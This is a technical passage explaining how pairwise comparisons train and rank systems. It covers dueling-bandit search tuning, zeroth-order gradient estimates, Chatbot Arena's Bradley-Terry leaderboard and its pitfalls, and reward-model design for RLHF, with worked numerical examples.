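The translation methods draw two outputs from one model and use the model's derivatives to work out how each weight affects the outputs' probabilities. A conventional search engine has no such probabilities, because it scores and sorts the documents for a query and returns the same list every time. Yue and Joachims (2009), in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*, therefore randomised the weights instead of the outputs. Their algorithm compares the engine's current setting with a slightly altered one and moves towards the altered one if it wins. This zeroth-order method runs the engine at two settings and never computes a derivative.

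### Dueling Bandit Gradient Descent

The algorithm, Dueling Bandit Gradient Descent (DBGD), needs starting weights w, a perturbation size d and a step size γ. For each query it takes these steps:

1. Draw a random direction U of length 1, with all directions equally likely.
2. Form the candidate weights w + dU.
3. Rank the documents with w and with w + dU, and show the user a mixture of the two rankings.
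4. Infer from the clicks which ranking won.
5. If the candidate won, replace w with w + γU. Otherwise keep w.

If a step leads outside the permitted set of weights, the algorithm goes to the nearest permitted point instead.

Search engineers call the mixing in line 3 interleaving. Users tend to click on the top results regardless of relevance, so click counts from two separate lists are hard to compare. In a mixed list, the same user chooses between results from both rankings on the same page. But *Optimizing Ranking Models in an Online Setting* (Oosterhuis and de Rijke, 2019) points out that interleaving needs many clicks to identify the better ranking reliably. The result of a single query's comparison is therefore noisy.

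### Regret

Because the engine tests settings on real users, Yue and Joachims measured regret, which is how much worse the settings shown were than the best possible setting. Each of the two settings in a comparison adds the best setting's probability of beating it, minus one half. If the best setting would beat w 70% of the time and the candidate 60% of the time, the query adds 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. The maximum is 1 per query. The engine is learning if total regret grows more slowly than the number of queries T, because the average regret per query then falls towards zero.

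The proof that DBGD achieves this assumes that every setting has a hidden value, and that this value is a smooth, strictly concave function of the weights, so it has a single peak. The chance of winning must depend only on the difference between two values, through an S-shaped link such as the Bradley-Terry formula. For large T, the expected regret is then at most about

10.2 · √(RnL) · T^(3/4),

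where n is the number of weights, R is the radius of the permitted set, and L is the fastest rate at which the chance of winning can change as the weights move. The bound on average regret falls as T^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many queries. With 367 weights and both R and L equal to 1, it drops below the maximum of 1 only after about 1.5 billion queries.

Oosterhuis and de Rijke showed that the assumptions cannot hold for a linear ranking function, which most of this research uses. Doubling every weight doubles every score and leaves the order of the documents unchanged, so no single setting is best. The value also cannot be smooth, because if two settings produce rankings of different quality, scaling both sets of weights towards zero brings the settings arbitrarily close together without changing either ranking, so no finite L exists.

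Yue and Joachims avoided the scaling problem in their search experiment by using only weight vectors of length 1. But the proof requires a convex set, and these vectors form the surface of a sphere, which is not convex. The value also still jumps whenever two documents swap places. *Learning from User Interactions with Rankings* (2020) restricts the objection to deterministic linear rankers. The objection may not apply to a ranker that draws its ranking at random, because small changes in the weights then change only the probabilities of the rankings.

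### Results in simulated searches

Yue and Joachims first tested DBGD on five artificial value functions with 50 weights. With the best perturbation size tested for each function, average regret ranged from 0.30 to 0.76, compared with about 1 for a random setting. They also ran a similar algorithm that received the exact probability of winning instead of a single win or loss. Its regret curves were very similar to DBGD's in the two problems they plotted, so the noise in single comparisons added little regret.

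The second test used Microsoft search data with 1,000 training queries, about 50 documents per query and 367 features per document. Simulated users compared rankings by NDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that is highest when the most relevant documents come first in the top ten. A ranking's chance of winning was the logistic function of ten times the difference in this score, so a ranking that scored 0.01 higher won only 52.5% of the time.

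After 10 million comparisons, DBGD scored 0.596, close to the 0.612 of a ranking SVM trained on graded documents. But DBGD used an average of 10,000 comparisons per training query, whereas the SVM had about 50 grades per query. DBGD scored almost the same, 0.595, when it collected 100 comparisons before each update, so a search engine whose operators can change the ranking only once a day could still use the method.

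### How one vote gives a gradient

Lu, Jadav and colleagues (2026), in *Online Convex Optimization with Dueling Feedback*, make the gradient estimate explicit. They compare w + dU with w − dU, so the two settings lie on opposite sides of the current one. The vote o is +1 if w + dU wins and −1 if w − dU wins. The estimate is

g = −(n / (2kd)) · o · U.

Here k is the slope at zero of the link, the function that converts the difference between two losses into an average vote. The value of k depends on the judge. For the Bradley-Terry model, k is 0.5, so a small advantage of x in loss gives an average vote of about x/2.

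To see why g works, suppose d is so small that the loss f is nearly linear between the two settings. Then w + dU has an advantage of −2d(∇f·U), and the average vote is k times that. For a given direction U, substituting this average into the formula gives an average estimate of n(∇f·U)U, which still points along U rather than the gradient.

Averaging over directions fixes this. U has length 1, so the squares of its n coordinates add up to 1 and each averages 1/n. The product of two different coordinates averages zero. The average of (∇f·U)U is therefore ∇f/n, and the average of g is ∇f. DBGD works on the same principle, but it compares the candidate with w itself and leaves w unchanged when the candidate loses, whereas Lu and colleagues' version updates w after either outcome.

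The estimate is biased because each increase in a setting's advantage raises its chance of winning by less than the last. With a single weight, a loss with a constant slope of 3 and d = 0.1, the two losses differ by 0.6, and the better setting wins 64.6% of the time under the Bradley-Terry model. The average estimate is 2.91, which is 2.9% too small. At d = 1 the better setting wins 99.8% of the time and the estimate averages only 1.00, because a judge who nearly always picks the same setting shows which one is better but almost nothing about how much better it is.

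Making d smaller reduces the bias but makes each estimate longer. With d = 0.05, the error falls to 0.7% and the length doubles from 10 to 20. If the loss itself curves, g has a second error, because it then estimates the gradient of f averaged over a ball of radius d around w. This error also shrinks as d gets smaller.

### Why the number of weights matters

The vote determines only whether g points along U or against it. The length of g is always n/(2kd). With k = 0.5 and d = 0.1, that is 20 for 2 weights and 10,000 for 1,000 weights. If the true gradient has length 1 in both cases, almost all of the estimate is noise. Averaging reduces the noise, but the number of votes needed to bring it down to the length of the gradient grows with the square of n, from about 400 for 2 weights to about 100 million for 1,000.

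This happens because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to the gradient. With 2 weights, a typical U has a component of about 0.7 along the gradient, so the losses differ by 0.14 and the better setting wins 53.5% of the time. With 1,000 weights, the typical component is 0.03, so moving along U barely changes the loss and the better setting wins only 50.2% of the time.

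### Faster rates for better-behaved losses

Lu and colleagues measure regret as the average loss of the two settings shown minus the loss of the best fixed setting. This is stricter than measuring regret by preferences. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the best setting beats one that is 5 points worse 99.3% of the time and one that is 10 points worse almost always, so both add nearly 0.5 to preference regret, even though the second is worse by twice as much. Their bounds also hold if the loss function changes between rounds.

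| Loss function | Regret after T comparisons, without logarithmic factors | Comparisons needed for a tenfold lower average |
|---|---|---|
| Convex | T^(3/4) | 10,000 times as many |
| Convex and smooth | T^(2/3) | 1,000 times as many |
| Strongly convex | T^(2/3) | 1,000 times as many |
| Strongly convex and smooth | T^(1/2) | 100 times as many |

Noise in the estimates adds regret proportional to n√T/(kd), and the bias and the perturbed settings add regret proportional to dT. The rates come from setting d proportional to T^(−1/4), which makes both terms grow as T^(3/4).

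If the loss is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes gradually, the increase in loss at one perturbed setting is nearly cancelled by the decrease at the opposite one. The second term in the regret then falls to d²T, and balancing the two terms gives regret that grows as T^(2/3). The link must also be smoother, so that its bias shrinks as d². If the loss is strongly convex instead, the noise term falls to n² log T/(k²d²), which again gives T^(2/3). When both conditions hold, the algorithm can shrink the region it explores as it learns, and regret grows only as T^(1/2). *Regret Analysis for Continuous Dueling Bandit* (2017) had already reached about this rate for a fixed loss, with regret measured in preferences.

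### When the link is unknown or flat

The estimate g requires k, but nobody knows a human judge's exact link function. An error in k makes g too long or too short by a constant factor, much like a badly chosen step size, but if k is zero the formula fails because it divides by k.

Saha, Koren and Mansour (2022), in *Dueling Convex Optimization with General Preferences*, drop k and take a step of fixed length away from the losing setting. The number of votes needed then depends on how the link behaves near zero, where they assume the average vote is roughly proportional to the p-th power of the difference in loss. Ordinary links such as Bradley-Terry have p = 1. A link with p = 3 is flat at zero, so small differences barely affect the judge's votes. If the constant of proportionality is 1, a difference of 0.1 gives an average vote of 0.1 when p is 1, but only 0.001 when p is 3. Detecting that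 difference takes on the order of a hundred votes when p is 1 and a million when p is 3.

To get within ε of the minimum, their method needs on the order of 1/ε^(4p) comparisons for a smooth convex loss, and 1/ε^(2p) if the loss is also strongly convex. With p = 3, halving ε multiplies the number of comparisons by 4,096 in the first case and by 64 in the second. For the logistic link, they prove a better rate of 1/ε³ in the convex case, so halving ε takes eight times as many comparisons. The general bound for convex losses also grows as n^(2p+1). The method doesn't require knowing the link, but choosing the step size requires knowing p.

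No method can learn from perturbations so small that the judge sees no difference. This often happens in search because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves the order of the documents unchanged. Yue and Joachims used larger perturbations partly for this reason.

*Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) tested on simulated robots how much it helps to know the link. Its sign method perturbs the weights of a control network, compares one run of each version and steps towards the winner. ZPG, an earlier method by Zhang and Ying, assumes a logistic link and uses it to convert votes into estimated differences in value. On a running robot called HalfCheetah, ZPG did better when the simulated judge followed a logistic link, scoring 1,734 against 1,589 for the sign method. When the judge followed a linear link, ZPG did worse by a larger margin, scoring 1,346 against 1,542.

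### Perturbing weights or sampling outputs

A first-order method samples its outputs from one setting and requires knowing how each weight changes their probabilities. It can then use a single judgement to adjust all the weights in a useful direction at once. If each feature lies between −1 and 1, the variance bound for the 2016 translation method grows at most in proportion to n, compared with n² for the perturbation estimate.

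Oosterhuis and de Rijke compared DBGD with their own first-order method for search, Pairwise Differentiable Gradient Descent (PDGD). PDGD draws the ranking at random, with higher-scoring documents more likely to come first. It infers preferences from clicks as Joachims did in 2002, but also assumes that the user prefers a clicked document to an unclicked one directly below it. It then raises the preferred document's score relative to the other's. To correct for position, it gives a pair less weight if the ranking shown was much more likely than the same ranking with the two documents swapped.

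The table shows NDCG@10 on three public datasets after a million simulated queries. The "almost random" users read from the top down and clicked on an irrelevant document 40% of the time and a perfect one 60% of the time.

| Method and feedback | Yahoo | MSLR | Istella |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBGD, exact comparison on each query | 0.744 | 0.438 | 0.584 |
| DBGD, ideal clicks | 0.730 | 0.426 | 0.554 |
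| DBGD, almost random clicks | 0.696 | 0.320 | 0.415 |
| PDGD, ideal clicks | 0.752 | 0.442 | 0.592 |
| PDGD, almost random clicks | 0.730 | 0.420 | 0.563 |

With ideal clicks, PDGD beat even the version of DBGD that always learned which setting ranked the current query better. Click noise therefore cannot be the only reason for DBGD's lower scores. Part of PDGD's advantage comes from extracting several document pairs from one page of results, while DBGD extracts only a single vote. Comparing many candidates per query speeds up DBGD at first, but its performance is no better after about 30,000 queries.

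Perturbation did better in the robot experiments. With a correctly specified link, Zhang and Ying's sign method scored 1,589 on HalfCheetah, while online DPO, a first-order method, scored 537. The control network had over 4,000 weights, so perturbation can work even when n is large. But all methods started from a network trained to imitate an expert, and the simulations were nearly deterministic, so one run was a good guide to a setting's quality. When outcomes vary more between runs, the judge has to compare batches of runs, and the smallest detectable difference between two settings shrinks only with the square root of the batch size.

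Perturbation also takes less work when no person has to judge the settings. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, perturb a language model and check automatically whether the preferred answer in a stored pair becomes more likely and the other less likely, so they can try many perturbations without collecting a new judgement. To limit the effect of dimension, they perturb only the output layer and assume that relatively few weights account for most of the gradient.

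Another way to reduce the number of judgements needed is to reuse them. DBGD discards each vote after one step. Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, instead fit a reward function to all past comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model. Their algorithm then picks the pair that maximises the sum of the two estimated rewards and a bonus for uncertainty about which is better. Regret grows roughly as √T, and they conclude that comparisons are statistically as efficient as direct rewards. The method requires a class of functions that contains the true reward, and a search over all possible pairs at every step.

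Perturbing parameters makes most sense when there are few of them and derivatives are unavailable. Lu and colleagues give as examples the weights for mixing several reward scores and the settings that control how a language model picks its next word. An operator may be able to change such settings without access to the model's internals, and with two of them, a few hundred votes give a usable direction for adjusting them. When a network has millions of weights and derivatives are available, sampling outputs uses human judgements far more efficiently.

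## Ranking chatbots from one vote per prompt

The methods so far use comparisons to change a model or its settings, but comparisons can also rank finished models. The best-known example is Chatbot Arena, a public website that grew out of a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023. A visitor types any prompt and sees answers from two anonymous chatbots. The visitor can keep chatting with both before voting for one or clicking "tie" or "both are bad". The site reveals the chatbots' names only after the vote.

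In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) say they chose comparisons because it is hard to hold so many different people to one grading standard. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast 240,000 votes on more than 50 chatbots. The site was later renamed LMArena and then, in January 2026, Arena. It reports more than 5 million users a month.

### From votes to a leaderboard

Visitors write their own prompts, so the site may get only one vote on any two answers. It can still pool the votes because it scores chatbots instead of answers. The Bradley-Terry model gives each chatbot one score for all prompts, and fitting it finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. Fifty chatbots form 1,225 pairs, but the fit estimates only 49 numbers because one score can be set to zero.

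At first the site used Elo ratings, which come from chess and change after every game. Elo adds K(1 − p) to the winner's score and subtracts it from the loser's, where K is a fixed number and p is the winner's probability of winning according to the scores before the game. This is a stochastic gradient step on the Bradley-Terry loss with a constant step size, so the scores keep fluctuating however many votes arrive. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024), in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, point out that scores updated this way do not converge to the true scores, whereas scores fitted to all votes at once do, if true scores exist. LMSYS, the research organisation that then ran the site, announced the switch to such a fit in December 2023 and reported much more stable ratings.

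*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) reports that the site chooses which two chatbots appear and changes its sampling weights as models come and go. Chiang and colleagues concentrated votes on chatbots of similar strength, where the outcome is most uncertain. To estimate the scores that equal sampling of all pairs would give, they divided each vote's loss by the probability of drawing that pair. A vote on a pair drawn 1% of the time therefore counts four times as much as a vote on a pair drawn 4% of the time.

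They also designed a sampler that favours the pairs whose confidence intervals would narrow most with another vote. In a simulation, random sampling needed 54% more votes than this sampler to estimate pairwise win rates to a given precision, but only 5% more to estimate the scores. A score draws on all of a chatbot's comparisons, so it depends less on which pairs the site picks.

Individual votes are noisy but far from random. When graduate students judged some of the same answers and checked the facts, they agreed with the visitors in 73 to 83% of cases and with each other in 79 to 90%.

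### A ranking for each prompt

One score per chatbot hides large differences between prompts. In a test by Chiang and colleagues with an AI judge, GPT-4 beat Llama-2-70b on 96.7% of prompts about programming games in Python, but on only 53.3% of prompts about films. A separate leaderboard for each topic would show these differences, but it would need too many votes. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SQL, a language for database queries, which accounts for 0.6% of prompts. A stable ranking takes 3,000 to 5,000 votes, so ranking chatbots on SQL would require around a million votes across all topics. A single prompt could not collect enough votes to rank chatbots this way.

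Frick and colleagues instead trained a language model to read a prompt z and output a list θ(z) of 130 scores, one for each chatbot. If chatbot i beat chatbot j on that prompt, the loss is

log(1 + exp(−(θ(z)ᵢ − θ(z)ⱼ))).

The network is trained using the RankNet loss, with chatbots in place of documents. If it output the same list for every prompt, it would reproduce the ordinary leaderboard.

A vote directly corrects only two of the 130 scores for one prompt. But all prompts share the network's parameters, so a vote on one SQL query also shifts the two chatbots' scores on similar prompts. No prompt therefore has to occur twice. Frick and colleagues started from language models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, replaced the final layer with one that outputs the scores, and trained the models in a single pass over up to 1.5 million votes.

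They then tested how well the networks predicted 41,507 other votes. The ordinary leaderboard predicted these votes better than a coin flip, and the best network's improvement over the leaderboard was several times larger than the leaderboard's improvement over a coin flip. Predictions kept improving with more votes and larger networks.

One version of the method also uses the "both are bad" votes, which give the scores a meaningful zero point. It adds a hypothetical bad chatbot with a score of 0 and sets the probability of a "both are bad" vote to 1/(1 + exp(θ(z)ᵢ) + exp(θ(z)ⱼ)). Visitors would be expected to reject both answers 33% of the time if both chatbots score 0, and 6% of the time if both score 2. Ordinary comparisons could not distinguish these two cases.

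Frick and colleagues could check the predicted rankings only in groups, because one vote on one prompt gives almost no information about the order of 130 chatbots. For Chinese prompts and for mathematics, the combined ranking from 100 to 250 prompts came close to the leaderboard fitted directly to the votes in that category.

Frick and colleagues also built routers, which send each prompt to the chatbot with the highest predicted score. In January 2025 their best router took first place on Chatbot Arena with 1,389 points, 25 more than the best single chatbot it could choose. On the site's scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, a 25-point lead means winning about 54% of direct comparisons. The router was the best of four and beat two based on larger networks, which they attribute to chance.

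Picking the best of several noisy scores exaggerates the lead. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that two identical copies of one model scored 1,052 and 1,069 on the site, with four other models between them. All four routers still beat the best single chatbot, so the advantage is probably real but smaller than 25 points. It nearly vanished on LiveBench, a test with objectively correct answers, where a router scored 59.3 and the best single model 59.2.

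### Connected comparisons

As in Bradley's taste tests, pooling works only if comparisons link all the chatbots, directly or through others. Otherwise, the difference between the unconnected groups is not identifiable.

Estimates are also less precise when votes connect two chatbots only through a long chain of others. Suppose 11 equally strong chatbots form a chain, with 1,000 votes between each pair of neighbours and none between the others. The estimated difference in strength between two neighbours has a variance of about 4/1,000. The variances add up over the ten links, so the estimated difference between the two ends has a standard error of √(40/1,000) = 0.2. An error of that size would make an even match look like 55 to 45. If the site spread the same 10,000 votes evenly over all 55 pairs, the standard error would be 0.063 for any two chatbots.

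For a fixed list of items, the connectivity measure of Pukdee and colleagues reduces to the Fiedler value, a standard measure of how hard it is to split a network in two. This value is about 25 times as high for the even spread as for the chain. In simulations with 16 items, Pukdee and colleagues lowered connectivity by drawing the losing item almost always from the worst items, or almost always from the best. Low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy.

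Chatbot Arena's comparisons are spread unevenly across models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that some models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while models from the startup Reka took part in at most 3.3%. The site had also cut the sampling rate of 205 models to almost zero without notice, although it listed only 47 as retired. Old votes still connect these models to the rest, but mostly through chains of intermediate models. LMArena later added a reweighting feature to its ranking software that can make existing votes count more for models with few comparisons, though it cannot replace missing votes.

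Some quantities remain unidentifiable even when every pair has plenty of votes. In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) try to identify which chatbot users vote carefully and which click at random. They propose showing users answers from a stronger and a weaker model, since careful users should pick the stronger model's answer more often. But if a user picks it 60% of the time, the user may be fully attentive and the stronger model may give the better answer in 60% of cases. Or the stronger model may always be better, and the user may be attentive only a fifth of the time and guess otherwise. The votes alone can't distinguish these two cases, so Cai and Li use outside information, such as a few dozen expert judgements that show how often the stronger model is better.

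### When no single score fits

Preferences can form a cycle, as when A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time, and C beats A 70% of the time. The fitted ranking then depends on which pairs the sampler draws.

| Pairs sampled | Fitted order | Prediction for the missing pair | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B and B–C | A, B, C | A beats C 98.8% | 30% |
| B–C and C–A | B, C, A | B beats A 95.5% | 10% |
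| C–A and A–B | C, A, B | C beats B 95.5% | 10% |

In the first row, odds of 9 to 1 for A over B and for B over C imply odds of 81 to 1 for A over C. Each of the three fits reproduces its own data perfectly, so that data can't show that the prediction for the missing pair is badly wrong. Two pairs are enough to connect three items, but detecting circular preferences requires a closed loop of comparisons.

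Sampling all three pairs reveals the problem but does not solve it, because the ranking depends on how often each pair is drawn. If the sampler draws them equally often, A comes first, B second and C third, and the fit predicts that A beats C 63% of the time. If it draws C–A twice as often as each of the others, all three scores are equal. If it draws C–A more often still, the order reverses, with C first and A last. Collecting more votes does not remove these differences, because the fit converges to different scores under each sampler, as the theorem by Pukdee and colleagues implies.

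Chiang and colleagues use a correction that gives every pair equal weight, which would put A first here. The ranking then doesn't depend on how often the site samples each pair, as long as it sometimes samples every pair, but equal weighting is itself a choice. They also describe another score, which averages the log odds over all chains of comparisons leading to a model. This score is well defined even when preferences are circular, but it requires a win rate for every pair.

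Pukdee and colleagues also point out that the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right if, for a given input, the winners come from one distribution and the losers are drawn independently from another. An output's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability among winners to its probability among losers. For example, an output that makes up 4% of winners and 2% of losers scores log 2, or 0.69. They warn that the model may not fit when someone creates the winner by editing the loser, because the two are then closely related.

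Even if Bradley-Terry holds exactly on every prompt, win rates averaged over many prompts generally don't follow it, as Frick and colleagues note. An overall leaderboard is then the closest Bradley-Terry fit to those averages, and it depends on the mix of prompts as well as the mix of pairs.

### When raters disagree

Raters who are each consistent can still produce circular preferences as a group. Suppose a third of raters rank three chatbots A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds of raters then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. As before, a sampler that draws only A–B and B–C puts A first, even though each chatbot is ranked first, second and third by equal numbers of raters.

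However, disagreement between judges cannot by itself explain a circle as strong as the one in the table. A person with a consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A", so across any group of such people the three percentages add up to at most 200. In the example they add up to 250, so at least some judges must be inconsistent or judge different pairs by different standards.

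The mix of voters affects the ranking even with only two chatbots. If programmers prefer A to B 90% of the time and other visitors prefer A only 20% of the time, A ranks first when programmers cast more than 43% of the votes. If each group casts half the votes, the fitted win rate for A is 55%, which is wrong for both groups. Chiang and colleagues expected their voters to be mainly hobbyists and researchers, so the leaderboard may not reflect what other users prefer.

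In *Consensus and fragmentation in academic publication preferences*, Van Buskirk, Hohmann and colleagues (2026) measured individual consistency and group disagreement in the same data. They asked 3,510 US professors to compare journals and conferences they would like to publish in, and collected 163,002 comparisons. They then computed a ranking for each person and each field with an algorithm that, like Bradley-Terry, gives each item one score.

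About 300 participants compared every possible pair on their lists, which let the researchers check partial samples against full sets. The survey began with random pairs, then matched winners with winners and losers with losers, and finally paired venues of similar rank until each had at least three comparisons. The researchers refitted the rankings with growing shares of each person's answers, once in the survey's order and once in random order. With the survey's order, the partial rankings approached the full ranking sooner and predicted the unused answers better. But people willing to judge every pair may have had shorter lists or firmer opinions than other participants.

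One score per venue described each person's choices well. Only 3.3% of answers contradicted the person's own ranking, although this figure makes the method look better than it is, because the ranking came from the same answers. Groups were harder to describe. A ranking based on everyone else in the field predicted 79.2% of an economist's choices but only 66.5% of a computer scientist's. Since individuals were consistent in every field, the researchers attribute the gap to real differences in preference, which more comparisons per person would not remove.

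The mix of respondents also influenced the field rankings. Men tended to favour venues that their field ranked higher, and they made up 68.5% of respondents but only 58.5% of professors in a national census. Professors at prestigious universities also favoured higher-ranked venues and were more likely to respond.

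## Reward models: one pair per prompt or a ranking of several answers

A chatbot on a public leaderboard appears in thousands of comparisons, but a single answer appears in only a few, and often just one. To train a chatbot, developers need scores for such answers, including answers that nobody has judged. As in the 2018 translation study, they fit a reward model to human judgements and then train on its scores, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). For chatbots, the reward model is usually a language model with a final layer that outputs a single number.

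Paid judges have limited time, so developers must choose between judging many prompts once and judging fewer prompts thoroughly. OpenAI and Meta chose differently.

### InstructGPT and Llama 2

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. About 40 contractors judged the answers, ranking between 4 and 9 for each prompt. A ranking of K answers implies K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 6 for four answers and 36 for nine. In earlier OpenAI work, judges had compared two answers at a time, and the researchers switched to rankings to collect comparisons faster. The training set covered about 33,000 prompts, so it held roughly 198,000 to 1.2 million pairs.

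When the researchers shuffled all these pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass. Each of a prompt's K answers appeared in K − 1 pairs, so an answer from a group of nine influenced eight separate updates. Keeping all the pairs from a prompt in the same batch and averaging their losses solved this and improved accuracy on new data. It also saved computation, because the network scores each of nine answers once instead of computing 72 scores for 36 separate pairs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* adds that the averaging keeps prompts with many answers from dominating. Without it, a prompt with nine answers would count six times as much as a prompt with four.

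Meta's researchers asked annotators for one choice at a time, mainly to make the prompts as diverse as possible (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023, *LLAMA 2*). An annotator wrote a prompt, chose the better of two answers and rated how much better it was, on a scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better" or unsure. Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons this way, about 43 times the number of prompts in OpenAI's set. The researchers made the two answers differ more by using different variants of the model and varying the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of words is.

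Both teams measured how often their reward models predicted human choices. OpenAI's model predicted 72.4% of choices by the contractors whose judgements it was trained on, and 69.6% of choices by other contractors. The contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so there was little room for improvement. Meta's helpfulness model predicted 63.2% of choices on its own helpfulness test. Its accuracy was 80.7% when annotators had called one answer significantly better and 54.7% when they saw almost no difference.

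The gap between 72% and 63% is poor evidence for rankings, because the two tests used different prompts, answers and judges, and a test with more near-ties is harder. Neither team tried the other's design on its own prompts. Meta's accuracy was still rising as data accumulated, so more comparisons helped, but this doesn't show whether they had to come from new prompts.

### The loss for a pair and for a ranking

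For one pair, both teams used the RankNet loss from web search. If w is the preferred answer and l the other, the loss and its gradient are

L = log(1 + exp(−(r(w) − r(l)))),

∇L = −(1 − p) · (∇r(w) − ∇r(l)),

where p is the Bradley-Terry probability that w wins.

Meta also used the annotators' strength ratings, by subtracting a margin m from the score difference inside the loss. If w leads by 1 point, 1 − p is 0.269 without a margin and 0.5 with a margin of 1, so the margin makes training push the scores apart more strongly. Touvron and colleagues gave clearer preferences a larger margin and found that this improved accuracy, especially on pairs that were easy to tell apart. The drawback is that a score difference no longer translates directly into a chance of winning.

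For a ranking, OpenAI averaged the pair loss over all K(K − 1)/2 pairs. The derivative of this average with respect to one answer's score is simple:

(expected wins − actual wins) / number of pairs.

If the model scores four answers equally, the expected number of wins for each is 1.5. The actual numbers of wins are 3, 2, 1 and 0, so a training step changes the four scores by amounts proportional to +0.25, +0.08, −0.08 and −0.25.

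The alternative is to treat the ranking as a single observation. The Plackett-Luce model assumes that the judge picks the best answer, then the best of those left, and so on, each time with probability proportional to exp(r). For three answers,

P(a, then b, then c) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)) + exp(r(c))) · exp(r(b)) / (exp(r(b)) + exp(r(c))).

Under the Plackett-Luce model, three answers with scores of 2, 1 and 0 have a 48.6% probability of being ranked in that order. For any two answers, the model gives the Bradley-Terry probability. Multiplying the three pair probabilities, as if the comparisons were independent, gives 47.1% instead. Treating the comparisons as independent also gives a 12.7% probability to circular outcomes, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, which a ranking cannot contain.

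Averaging over pairs therefore uses a slightly wrong likelihood. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved that if rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model and the reward is linear in known features, averaging over pairs and using the full likelihood both converge to the true reward, but the full likelihood is more precise with a lot of data. If the answers are about equally good, one can calculate that averaging over pairs needs about 7% more rankings of four answers, or 14% more rankings of nine, to match the full likelihood's precision.

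Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, found that direct preference optimization (DPO) did slightly better with the full Plackett-Luce likelihood than with pairs. A reward model had ranked five answers per prompt. After the same number of training steps on a model with 0.5 billion parameters, the correlation with the target ranking was 0.113 for the Plackett-Luce version and 0.100 for the pairwise one. The comparison may overstate the benefit of the full likelihood, because pairwise DPO splits each ranking of five into ten pairs. If both methods processed equally many examples per step, the pairwise one got through only a tenth as many rankings.

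### The best number of comparisons per prompt

Suppose developers judge m independent pairs on each of n prompts and average the resulting gradients. Prompts differ in what makes an answer good, so the average gradient varies from prompt to prompt, with variance t². Pairs for the same prompt also vary, because the sampled answers differ and judges are inconsistent. Call this variance s². The first kind of variation averages out over n prompts and the second over nm pairs, so the variance of the overall average is

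t²/n + s²/(nm).

If prompts are free and the total number of comparisons N = nm is fixed, the variance is (s² + m·t²)/N, which rises with m, so one comparison per prompt is best. With s² = 4, t² = 1 and 12,000 comparisons, judging six pairs on each of 2,000 prompts gives twice the variance of judging one pair on each of 12,000. Extra comparisons on the same prompts reduce only the variance due to s², and they don't correct for a narrow choice of prompts.

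Prompts are rarely free. Someone has to write or collect them, and the judge has to read them. If each prompt costs c_p and each comparison c_c, a budget B pays for n = B/(c_p + m·c_c) prompts, and the variance becomes

(t² + s²/m) · (c_p + m·c_c) / B.

Multiplying out leaves two terms that depend on m, namely m·t²·c_c and s²·c_p/m. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

m = √(s²·c_p / (t²·c_c)).

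With s² = 4, t² = 1 and a prompt costing as much as a comparison, the best number of comparisons per prompt is 2. Using either one or four would raise the variance by only 11%. If a prompt cost ten times as much as a comparison, the best number would be about 6. Noisier judges increase s², which also raises the best number.

By this reasoning alone, each company should have used the other's design. Meta's annotators wrote their own prompts, which takes time and favours several comparisons per prompt. OpenAI drew many of its prompts from customers already using earlier versions of the model, so additional prompts should have been easier to get. But neither team published estimates of s² and t², and OpenAI's contractors did not judge independent pairs.

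*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) derives a similar split for a later stage of training, where the chatbot generates K answers to each of n prompts and the reward model scores them. One part of the error bound shrinks as 1/√(nK). The other shrinks as 1/√n, so generating more answers per prompt doesn't reduce it.

### What changes when the pairs come from a ranking

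Pairs from one ranking share answers, so their results are correlated. Suppose K answers are equally good and the judge puts them in random order. If answer A beats B, A probably ranks high, so it also beats C two times in three. An answer's number of wins is equally likely to be anything from 0 to K − 1, which has a variance of (K² − 1)/12. If its K − 1 comparisons were independent coin tosses, the variance would be (K − 1)/4. The variance under ranking is (K + 1)/3 times as large, so the pairs are equivalent to only 3/(K + 1) as many independent ones. The 6 pairs from four answers are equivalent to 3.6 independent pairs, and the 36 pairs from nine answers are equivalent to 10.8.

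But a ranking also saves reading, because four ranked answers yield the equivalent of 3.6 pairs, which would require reading 7.2 answers if every pair were fresh. The table shows the effect for s² = 4 and t² = 1 if reading an answer uses half as much of the budget as a comparison and sorting the answers uses none. The last two columns give the variance for the same budget, relative to one pair per prompt.

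| Answers ranked | Pairs | Worth in independent pairs | Variance, free prompts | Variance, prompt costs as much as a comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 3 | 2.25 | 83% | 69% |
| 4 | 6 | 3.6 | 84% | 63% |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 90% | 63% |
| 9 | 36 | 10.8 | 123% | 75% |

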